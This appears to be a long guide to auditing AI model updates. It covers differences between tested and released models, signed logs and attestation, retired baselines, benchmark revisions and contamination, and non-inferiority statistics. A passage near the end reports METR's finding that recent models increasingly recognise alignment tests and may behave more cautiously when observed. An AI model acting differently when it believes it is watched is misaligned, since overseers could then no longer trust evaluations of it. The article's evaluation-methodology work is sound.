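Even a carefully recorded test result may describe a model that the public never receives. In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests reasoning with abstract puzzles, try an early version of o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that this version scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI released o3 the following April. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% on the same set of puzzles at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

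OpenAI confirmed that the two were different models. The released o3 had less computation available for each answer, accepted images as well as text, and had further training for chat and other products. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not directly trained the release on it. With so many differences, nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much each contributed to the drop.

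Even the scores for the released model depend on how unanswered puzzles are counted. At medium effort, o3 returned answers to only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. If it had left them out, the score would have been about 57%. At high effort, o3 answered 37 puzzles and solved 82% of those. The puzzles it finished first tended to be the ones it got right, so ARC Prize kept the 82% figure off its leaderboard.

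Also in April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its high ranking on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The ranking belonged to a different version, called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder reported that they showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The released version later ranked below rivals that were months old, according to Neowin.

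In Meta's partial defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the company had correctly labelled the model as experimental and that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. But Meta had not indicated that the results did not apply to the downloadable model. An accurate version name was not enough, because readers also needed to know how that version related to the released one. Under LMArena's policy, updated in September 2025, a score based on pre-release votes stays marked as preliminary until the public version has enough votes.

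Outside tests before a release can leave the same question open. SecureBio had access to two GPT-5.5 checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the API's biological filters switched off. It ran its question sets only on the later checkpoint, at a very high reasoning setting. That checkpoint scored 52.0% on practical virology questions, better than every human expert who had taken the test. Three specialists also spent about 22 hours in total talking to the two checkpoints.

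SecureBio reports the dates, the reasoning level, the number of runs and the refusal rates, but not whether either checkpoint had the same weights as the GPT-5.5 that OpenAI released. A reader therefore cannot assume that the 52.0% applies to the public model.

The missing filters also limit the findings on refusals. On a set of requests that a model ought to refuse, the later checkpoint, tested without filters, refused fewer than GPT-5.4 had with its filters on. Because of this difference, SecureBio drew no clear conclusion about how well the new model would refuse in deployment. Switching the filters off was reasonable for measuring what the model knew, but a claim about the product would need a second run with them on.

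Testing early checkpoints is still useful because it gives the developer time to fix what the auditor finds. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) confirms that the company gives outside assessors early checkpoints and, for some work, models with fewer safeguards. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that assessors also received the final launch candidates for o3. With access to both, an auditor can do the longer work on an early checkpoint and repeat a short set of tests on the launch candidate. The record should give the hashes of both models and describe any training in between.

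Confidentiality may prevent the auditor from publishing all of this. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released with the same document treat unreleased models as confidential, including individual snapshots and their outputs.

### Showing that nobody altered or selected the results

An accurate record of one test can mislead if the developer ran many tests and published only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena's main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Variants tested on the image leaderboard brought the total to 43. When a company picks the highest of so many scores, part of its lead is likely to be luck. LMArena's September 2025 policy still allowed developers to test several unreleased variants.

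A tester can fairly easily guard records against later alteration by signing each one with a secret digital key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key. If every entry in the log also contains the hash of the entry before it, changing an old entry breaks the chain. The tester could still rebuild the whole chain and sign it again, so somebody else has to hold a recent hash. A timestamping service can do this by adding the time to the hash and signing both, which proves that the record existed by then.

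Selection is harder to rule out. A tester can guard against it by writing the test plan in advance, including the questions, settings, number of runs and scoring rule, and publishing the plan's hash. When the tester reveals the plan after the test, anyone can check that it has not changed. This works well for an outside auditor who timestamps the plan before receiving access to the model. If SecureBio had done this on 1 April 2026, its readers could have been sure that the following week's scores had not influenced the plan.

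A developer can test its own model privately at any time, so it could publish the hash of a convenient plan after seeing the results, or publish the hashes of 20 plans and reveal only one. With a numbered public log, readers could at least see that there were plans the developer never revealed. The auditor can also wait until the developer has committed to a weights hash and then draw questions at random from a large private collection, so that the developer can't choose the version that happens to do best on them.

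None of this shows that the weights with a given hash produced the answers. Hardware attestation can, through a signed report from a secure processor stating which software and data it ran. The processor hashes the software before starting it, the software hashes the weights, and the processor signs the hashes with a key that its manufacturer can vouch for. Apple uses the technique in Private Cloud Compute, where a user's device sends requests only to servers whose software appears in a public log. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) describes a prototype that ran safety benchmarks on a Llama 3.1 model in such a protected environment.

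Attestation is reliable only if the key stays secret. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted attestation keys from Intel processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. This is a serious weakness in an audit because the developer or its cloud provider has physical access to the machines.

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The developer commits to a set of weights, much as it would by publishing their hash, then runs the model and produces a proof that those weights turn a given prompt into a given output. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) generated a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for the 1,200 answers in version B's record would take 300 hours. These systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with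 whole-number approximations, so a proof may apply to a slightly different model from the one customers use.

| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open | Cost | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed log | Who signed each entry, and that nobody changed it after an outsider received the hash | Whether the entries are true and complete | Very low | Routine for website certificates and software |
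| Trusted timestamp | That a file existed by a certain time | How long it had existed; whether its contents are true | Very low | An internet standard since 2001; recognised in EU law |
| Hash of the test plan | That the plan did not change after publication | Private tests beforehand; plans that the tester never reveals | Staff time, and less freedom to adapt the test | Advance registration is common in clinical trials, though usually without a hash |
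| Hardware attestation | That known software ran with known weights | Faults in that software; physical attacks on the chip | Suitable chips, engineering work and some loss of speed | Commercial cloud services; prototype audits |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That the committed weights gave a certain output | Whether the questions were fair; differences due to approximation | Very high computing cost | Research, mostly on models far smaller than the leading ones |

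For most changes, a signed and timestamped record with a plan written in advance seems a reasonable standard, since it takes little more work than good record-keeping. Attestation is worth the extra effort when a developer has a strong reason to submit a weaker model than it sells, for example in a test of dangerous capabilities. Proof about the audit doesn't show which model customers receive the next day unless the developer also provides such proof for their requests. Otherwise, detecting a swapped model takes separate tests.

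### When the old version is retired

Running a new test on an old version requires access to that version, even if its earlier scores are on record. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic told developers that Claude Opus 4.5 would leave the Claude API on 22 January 2027. Opus 4.5 is the fixed baseline for Anthropic's promised reports on sabotage risk. Once it leaves the API, ordinary API customers will be unable to test new models against it and judge for themselves whether they clearly exceed it. Other platforms that offer Opus 4.5 may retire it on different dates.

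In mid-November 2026, OpenAI's list of deprecations gave 11 December as the shutdown date for the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 and the April 2025 snapshot of o3. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. But the list shows that several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots got only three months' notice, on 14 October 2026 for a shutdown on 14 January 2027. An auditor planning a year of comparisons should therefore not rely on getting six months' notice. OpenAI may let some customers pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

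A model can remain available through an API after it is removed from a product. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but made no change to the API at that time, as OpenAI (2026) had announced. According to OpenAI's *Model release notes*, o3 was to leave ChatGPT in August, also with no API change at that time. While a model is available in the API but not in ChatGPT, outsiders can test the bare model but not the deployed system.

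In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. From then on, the promise also covers models in significant internal use. Anthropic lists the loss of research on past models among the downsides of retiring models. It does not promise access to them, because the cost of serving models grows roughly in proportion to their number.

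Anthropic has made one exception, for Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* states that paying users can still use it and that others can apply for API access. Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for later models. OpenAI's deprecation policy sets notice periods but does not promise to preserve weights.

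量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes a campaign by admirers of GPT-4o, whose earliest API snapshot was due to close on 23 October 2026. One campaigner proposed that OpenAI adopt an archive policy for retired models and publish GPT-4o's weights, but not its training data or methods. The campaigners mainly miss the model's manner, but publishing the weights would also let any auditor rerun the model. However, anyone could then retrain it to remove its refusals, which would be more dangerous with a more capable model.

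An auditor could test an old version if the developer stored it and agreed to run it for a few days on request. The weights would not have to be public, and the service would not have to be permanent. The developer would need to store the system prompts, filters, tools and serving software along with the weights, since the weights alone would not recreate the deployed system.

Testers also have to preserve their own materials. A harness that uses GPT-4.1 as its grader will need a new grader after 14 January 2027, and OpenAI has scheduled its hosted testing service to shut down on 30 November 2026. If testers save transcripts, a new grader can mark the old model's answers alongside the new model's, but only for questions they asked the old model while it was still running. Before the developer in the example switches off version A, it should therefore run that version on every test it may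 later need for comparison.

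## Choosing baselines and keeping them comparable

A baseline is the version, score or threshold that the developer and the auditor judge a changed system against. There are several kinds, and version B can do well against one and badly against another. The developer has to decide what it will later want to compare with version A so that it knows which tests to run before switching A off.

### Five kinds of baseline

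| Baseline | Question it answers | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| The version now in use | Will users get something worse than they have today? | The current version is already poor, or quality has slipped a little with each release |
| A fixed older version | How far has the system moved since an agreed date? | The older version is so weak that almost any successor beats it |
| An absolute risk threshold | Is the system too dangerous to release without more safeguards, whatever came before it? | Testers did not bring out the model's full abilities, or the threshold is too vague to check |
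| People working without AI | What does the system add to what people can already do? | The people tested were few, unrepresentative or short of time |
| A written behaviour specification | Does the system behave as its developer promised? | The wording is loose, or the developer rewrote it between versions |

The developer will probably compare B with A first, because A is what its users have today. This comparison can set too low a standard. If A and B give equally dangerous advice to people in distress, B is no worse than A, but both may be unfit for release.

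Some thresholds that look absolute depend on a comparison with the past. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi describes an investigation at Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought this meant that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 in its card for a Haiku model. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate to about 1.9, but because the set of models changed, this increase does not by itself show that progress sped up after the Haiku card. A reader who compared these estimates only with one another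 might see little to worry about, although all of them describe much faster progress than in 2024.

Comparisons between models and people depend on which people are measured. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its researchers' peers, on tasks unlike real work. When METR enlarged its test in January 2026, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. According to METR's later analysis, 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length.

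These errors matter less when comparing two versions, because both attempt the same tasks with the same doubtful times attached. They matter much more when someone takes a 12-hour horizon to describe a working day. One of the measure's main authors warned in a January post published by METR (2026) that the horizon is not how long an AI system can work on its own.

When a behaviour has no earlier score, an auditor can judge the new version against a written specification alone. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution for this sort of purpose. But if B's developer changes its specification from "give thorough answers" to "give short answers" just before the release, B could follow the new text better than A followed the old one, while leaving out warnings that A would have included. The auditor should score both versions against the same text, and preferably score both against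 the old text and the new.

### What developers compare in practice

OpenAI measured factual errors in its late October update to GPT-6 Luna against two baselines, the 7 October version and the August model. The 7 October version is the baseline that matters for deciding whether to release the update, because the update replaced that version. The comparison with the August model shows how errors changed over a longer period.

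The fairest baseline for a new model is usually the model that the same users would otherwise have, at the same reasoning setting. Model names alone don't identify that baseline. OpenAI's Ted Sanders, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that a version number reflects the order of release, the relationship to other releases and the size of the improvement. OpenAI also sells models in four sizes, from Luna through Terra and Sol to Astra, and larger ones generally perform better, so a new Sol will look good beside an old Luna.

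OpenAI's documents on different models cover some of the same behaviours, and those on GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 both include resistance to jailbreaks. When a developer changes what a model refuses, as OpenAI did before it released GPT-6.2, it should report how often each version refuses dangerous requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, which testers call over-refusal. Both measurements are needed because a model can resist more jailbreaks simply by refusing more of everything.

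Tests of dangerous capabilities often use baselines other than an earlier model's score. SecureBio's virology test used human experts, and Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 compared the pace of progress with that of an earlier period. An earlier model's score is of little use as a baseline if the two configurations differ in something that affects the result, as the filters did in SecureBio's refusal tests.

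Some behaviours have no earlier figure to use as a baseline. OpenAI had no routine flattery score to compare with its GPT-4o update in 2025, and it had no reason to count goblins before its models began mentioning them unusually often. A developer can often fill such a gap afterwards by counting goblins in saved answers, or by running a new flattery test on the old version if it can still run that version. The possible need to measure a behaviour that nobody anticipated is another reason to keep transcripts as well as scores.

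### How eight small losses add up

Suppose a developer lets each release score at most one point below its predecessor on a set of health questions. The starting version scores 90 out of 100, and each later release scores one point lower than the last. After eight more releases, the score is 82. Every release has passed the check, but wrong answers have risen from 10% to 18%. In general, a limit of *m* points per release allows a loss of up to *n* × *m* points over *n* releases.

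Medical statisticians call a similar problem biocreep. If each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last one approved, a series of successful trials can end with a drug that is much worse than the first.

The remedy is to keep a fixed version, called an anchor, and set a second limit on the total loss against it. If the developer in the example allowed a total loss of three points, the first three releases would pass and the fourth, at 86, would fail. The developer still needs to compare each release with the current version. If one release raises the score from 90 to 96 and the next lowers it to 91, users lose five points even though the score is one point above the anchor's. The update to GPT-6 Luna followed the same pattern on factual errors, so a developer that compared it only with the August model would have missed the decline since 7 October.

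Developers have to replace an anchor when they retire the old model, and the replacement can let losses build up again. Suppose a developer allows a total loss of three points from its anchor, and the second release has already lost two. If that release becomes the new anchor and the allowance resets to three, the total permitted loss grows to five points. The developer should instead count the two points already lost against the allowance, which leaves one point until a later release recovers some of the loss.

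A moving baseline can also hide changes that aren't scored. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a conceptual paper with no experiments, proposes a measure of how much an update changes a system's decisions. For each request, the tester records whether each version answers, declines, passes it to a person or approves an action. Drift is the share of requests on which the old and new versions decide differently. A changed decision may be an improvement, so the measure only identifies requests that someone should inspect.

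The formula in *RADE* compares consecutive versions. If each of eight updates changes the decision on 1% of requests, the eighth version could differ from the original on anywhere from 0% to 8% of requests, depending on whether later updates reverse earlier changes or affect new requests. To measure the total difference, the tester can compare the latest decisions with the anchor's saved decisions, which takes almost no extra work if the questions stay the same. The formula also misses cases where a wrong answer replaces a right one, since both count as answers, and Abbas and colleagues advise testers to score correctness separately.

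### When the test changes

An anchor only helps if the test stays the same. In January 2026, METR expanded its set of time-horizon tasks from 170 to 228 and named the new version Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. It also moved the tests from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect, developed by the UK's AI Security Institute.

The change of tasks raised some models' horizons and lowered others'. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, from 289 minutes to 320. On the new tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon is therefore 1.5 times as long as GPT-5's. Comparing the new figure for Opus 4.5 with the old one for GPT-5 would give a ratio of 2.3 instead. No single conversion factor could correct this, because each model's horizon changed by a different percentage.

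A little arithmetic shows what is missing from a mixed comparison. The difference between B's score on a new test and A's score on an old one is the sum of two parts:

- B's score on the new test minus A's score on the new test, which is the effect of changing the model
- A's score on the new test minus A's score on the old test, which is the effect of changing the test.

Both parts include A's score on the new test. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the model. If version A is no longer available but the old test is, the developer can run B on the old test instead and compare its score with A's earlier score.

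In December 2024, OpenAI claimed that its o3 model solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. The following April, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, got about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* notes that the December model was a pre-release version and that the set of problems had also changed, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

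METR checked its change of harness, from Vivaria to Inspect, more carefully. It ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses, so that the tasks could not explain any difference. The estimate for o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only o3 and GPT-4o showed differences too large to put down easily to chance, and both did better in Vivaria. METR concluded that most of the overall change came from the new tasks and random variation.

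METR re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had figures on the old tasks. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some were too weak to affect the trend. For two models, METR had run the new tasks in the old harness before the provider withdrew the models. To draw a trend back to 2019, it joined the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new figures for later models. The horizon doubled about every 196 days in both the old series and the joined one. For models released since 2023, however, the doubling time was 131 days in the joined series, down from 165 in the old one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the two sets of estimates separately and links to the raw data, so readers can see where the series breaks.

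METR corrected its time horizon estimates on 3 March without running old models again. It assumes that a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>). Here *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half, and β determines how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of *h* and β that best fit each model's successes and failures. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the software had also penalised steep curves by mistake. This made the curves too flat, which lengthened strong models' horizons and shortened weak models' horizons, exaggerating the gap between them. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR could recalculate the figures from saved results because the tasks and the models' attempts had not changed.

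These cases suggest a rule for any change to a test:

- If only the marking or the analysis has changed, recalculate the old scores from saved transcripts.
- If the questions or the harness have changed, run the old version again on the new test.
- If the old version is no longer available, run the new version on the old test, as long as that test is still sound.
- If neither is possible, end the old series and start another, with a visible gap between them.

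### What a faulty test does to a comparison

FrontierMath went through a larger correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released the corrected version on 12 June. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models rank in a similar order on the new version but all score higher.

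The errors can hide a regression even though the ranking is similar. If the answer key is wrong for 42% of a test's questions, and correct answers to those questions never earn a point, then a version that scores 10 points lower on the sound questions scores only 5.8 points lower on the whole test. A rule that allows a drop of one point on the whole test would therefore allow a loss of up to 1.7 points on the sound questions. The errors in FrontierMath may not all have worked this way, but any question on which good and bad answers get the same mark makes a test less sensitive to change.

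Epoch kept a link to the first version, which lets readers interpret scores published before June. It has also tested older models on the corrected version. One of these, GPT-5 mini, released in August 2025, scores 12% on the hardest tier of that version, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini*. Two of the three models compared with it have no score for that tier. Leaving their entries blank is better than using scores from the old version.

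### A long series from OpenAI

Developers can use some measures on the same material for years. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published figures showing how well the company's models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that developers use this measure to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. OpenAI tested 13 models on one fixed set of material from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training.

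Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The tester averages the logarithms of these probabilities and reverses the sign, so a lower result means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Every model was tested on the same held-out set, so a change in the test data cannot explain the faster decline.

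A change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens might explain some of the differences between their scores. Suppose one model splits a text into 250 tokens and scores 0.90 per token, where lower is better, and another splits it into 225 tokens and scores 1.00. The second appears worse, but both total 225 over the whole text, so they predict it equally well. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports a concern that the figures may not account for a change of this kind between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It also notes that the held-out set is small and that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact, though thezvi doubts this.

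With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same set and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two scores can be compared directly because both companies use the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. For comparisons with other companies' models, Microsoft suggested measuring the score per byte of text, which removes the effect of token length.

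The series covers base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on the graph, and thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from further training and reasoning. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces OpenAI's own list of limits, one of which is that reasoning step by step makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Versions A and B in the invented example share a base model, so they would have the same score. A series like OpenAI's can help people follow the pace of the field, but it can't show whether further training has made an assistant worse.

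### Public and secret questions

Publishing a test's questions lets outsiders find mistakes in them, but it also puts the questions where developers collect training data. This especially distorts comparisons between versions. If the older version finished training before the questions appeared online and the newer one finished afterwards, the newer one may have trained on the answers, and its higher score may not mean it has improved at anything else.

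About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so the developer of a new model could have trained on them. METR recalculated its estimates without those tasks. Most models' time horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few tasks in AI research engineering, including one that Opus 4.6 completed every time and Opus 4.5 had always failed.

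Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at tasks like these, where the goal is to make a program run faster or raise a score, and METR considers the results legitimate. So the drop is weak evidence of contamination. A better check would be whether the new version improves more on public questions than on secret ones of the same type and difficulty.

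Keeping a test's questions secret may not prevent developers from training for it if the topics are known. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could train for the published topics of METR's tasks, perhaps without meaning to. The risk was greatest in 2025, when the leading models had time horizons of one to four hours and only 14 tasks were that long.

But secrecy makes errors harder to find. Epoch has published only 12 FrontierMath problems, mainly so that researchers can see how the test works, according to Our World in Data. In an earlier analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. The 2026 review found more than four times that share. Other mathematicians might have noticed many of the mistakes sooner if they could have read the problems.

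It also matters who the questions are kept secret from. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, which is used to rank OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know that an AI company was sponsoring the benchmark. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and when Epoch did disclose it, it did not at first explain their agreement on data access and ownership. An auditor who relies on a secret test should state who owns it and who has seen the questions and answers.

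Even a well-guarded test becomes less secret with use. Each time an auditor runs it through a developer's API, the questions reach the developer's servers. The developer can also learn from the scores alone if it submits many candidates and keeps the best. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a persistent set of questions and a fresh one. The persistent set lets the auditor compare the new version with its anchor, and the fresh set shows whether an improvement extends to questions the developer could not have prepared for. The fresh questions have no earlier scores, so the auditor must also run them on the old version.

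A model may give untypical answers on an alignment test even if it has never seen the questions. In a note published in November 2026, METR compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looks fake. If B recognises a test that A took for real work, B may score better because it is more cautious when observed. The two versions have then taken the test under different conditions, which rerunning A will not correct.

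### Retiring a test

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly everything in it, so it can no longer measure how capable they are. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for the model's time horizon stretched from 5 hours to 66. A developer trying to show that a model stays below a dangerous level could do little with a range that wide.

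A saturated test may still be worth keeping in a regression suite. If version A gets every question right, the test cannot show that B is better, but it will reveal a basic skill that B has lost. To save money, the developer can run it less often or use a random sample of the questions. But once the parties agree that a question is faulty, they should stop using it in decisions, remove it from the scores of both versions and keep the original on file.

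The replacement for a saturated test can be too hard to serve as a baseline. By late 2026, the best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier was 100%. Epoch had announced a new test, FrontierMath Erdős, in September. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes it as 68 significant problems that were still unsolved in August. AI systems have to prove or disprove them within a fixed budget, in a form that a computer can check, and there is no answer key that could leak. But if an older model solves none of the problems, the test can't show that its successor has become much worse at ordinary mathematics, because both would score zero.

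A developer therefore needs some questions that the current version usually gets right, some that it gets right about half the time and some that it usually fails. Before replacing a test, the developer should run the old and new tests on both the current and proposed versions. Those four scores show how much switching tests changes each version's score. They also give the new test a baseline from the current version while that version is still available.

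## Telling a real regression from noise

Suppose the developer and the auditor agree to use version A as the baseline for judging version B. They run each version once on the same 1,000 prompts, chosen because they might draw an unsafe answer. A responds safely to 950 and B to 935, so B appears to be 1.5 percentage points worse. But both versions would have scored a little differently on another day or with other prompts, so a gap of 15 prompts could be due to chance.

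### Comparing totals and comparing answers

The simplest check uses only the two totals. A score's standard error is the typical distance between the score and the value it would settle at over endless prompts of the same kind. For a share *s* of *n* unrelated prompts, it is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), or 0.69 points for A and 0.78 for B. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, 1.04 points. Dividing the observed difference of 1.5 points by this gives a *z* of about 1.44. If A and B were equally safe, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 15% of the time. That probability is the *p*-value. Researchers usually call a difference significant when the *p*-value is below 5%, which requires a *z* of at least 1.96.

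This check would be right if A and B had answered different prompts. When two models answer the same ones, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing them question by question. Some questions are hard for almost any model, and a paired comparison removes the variation that the two models share. It needs the individual results as well as the totals:

| | B safe | B unsafe | Total |
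|---|---|---|---|
| A safe | 910 | 40 | 950 |
| A unsafe | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 935 | 65 | 1,000 |

McNemar's test uses only the 65 prompts on which the two versions differed, because the 910 that both handled safely and the 25 that neither did give no evidence about which version is safer. If the versions were equally safe, each of the 65 would be as likely to favor one version as the other, like a coin toss. The test divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum: *z* = (40 − 25)/√65, or about 1.86, with a *p*-value of about 0.06. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) instead calculates the coin-toss probability exactly, while *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts 1 from the difference before dividing. Either method raises the *p*-value here to about 0.08.

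A confidence interval is easier to use than a *p*-value of 0.06, which is not the probability that B is as safe as A. The interval gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The paired standard error is √((0.065 − 0.015²)/1,000), or 0.80 points, where 0.065 is the share of prompts on which the versions differed. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of −1.5, from about −3.1 to +0.1 points. B could be as safe as A, or its safety could have dropped by about twice the measured 1.5 points.

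### How much worse is acceptable

B is non-inferior to A if it is worse by less than a margin the parties have agreed to tolerate. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines the margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, and requires researchers to set it before they see the data. A test shows non-inferiority only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

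Medical researchers use this method to find out whether a milder treatment is good enough. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites the CAP-IT trial, which tested lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin in children with pneumonia. The trial set a margin of 8 points and measured a difference of 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9. Because the whole interval was within the margin, the trial showed non-inferiority.

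If the margin for version B is 2 points, B does not pass, because its interval extends to −3.1. A 90% interval like CAP-IT's would still extend to −2.8. The same 1,000 prompts therefore don't show a significant regression, but they also don't show that the loss is under 2 points. The developer can truthfully report the first result and the auditor the second, but neither result settles which of them should have to produce more evidence.

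Releasing a model whenever the tests detect no harm is risky because a noisier test is easier to pass. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulated a model with 32 skills, each tested on 512 examples, where one skill had declined slightly more than the tolerance allowed. A rule that blocked the model only if a test detected a significant loss released it in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for a rule that required non-inferiority on every skill. A decline so close to the limit is a hard case, but a developer can't know in advance that its own regressions will be larger.

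The margin should depend on how much harm the extra failures would cause. If A gives an unsafe answer to 5% of the prompts, a loss of 2 points raises this to 7%, which is 40% more unsafe answers. A margin that suits formatting errors could be far too wide for advice about suicide. The parties should check whether a slightly different margin would change their conclusion. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), which tests whether compressed models still write working code, uses a margin of 3 points and reports that its verdicts stay the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1.

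### How many prompts the test needs

Before running a test, the parties can calculate how large it needs to be. Suppose B is exactly as safe as A. The measured difference will still vary around zero, and B will pass only if that difference minus 1.96 standard errors is above the margin's lower limit. A measurement falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value only 20% of the time. For B to have an 80% chance of passing, known as 80% power, the margin must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.

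When the true difference is zero and the versions disagree on 6.5% of prompts, the standard error is √(0.065/*n*). Setting the margin *m* equal to 2.80 times this and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 7.85 × 0.065/*m*².

The test needs about 1,280 prompts for a margin of 2 points (*m* = 0.02). Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts, so a 1-point margin needs about 5,100. With the original 1,000 prompts, B would have had only a 70% chance of passing the test with a 2-point margin, even if it had been exactly as safe as A.

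The test needs many more prompts if B is even slightly worse. If B is truly 1 point worse, it is only 1 point from the 2-point limit, so the test needs about 5,100 prompts for the same chance of passing. If the true loss is the 1.5 points that the first test measured, the test needs about 20,000. A developer that expects B to be a little worse may find it easier to repair B than to prove that the loss is tolerable.

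The number of prompts needed also depends on how often the versions disagree. An update that changed the result on 13% of prompts would need twice as many test prompts as one that changed 6.5%, even if the average stayed the same. The developer can estimate this rate from earlier updates or a small pilot test. If it can't run enough prompts, it is better to find that out before the test. *CoVeR* (2026) tests a way of checking answers less often. The method met a 2-point margin on all the datasets where the comparison was meaningful, but on one of them the test was too small to show whether it met a 1-point margin.

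### Repeated answers and related prompts

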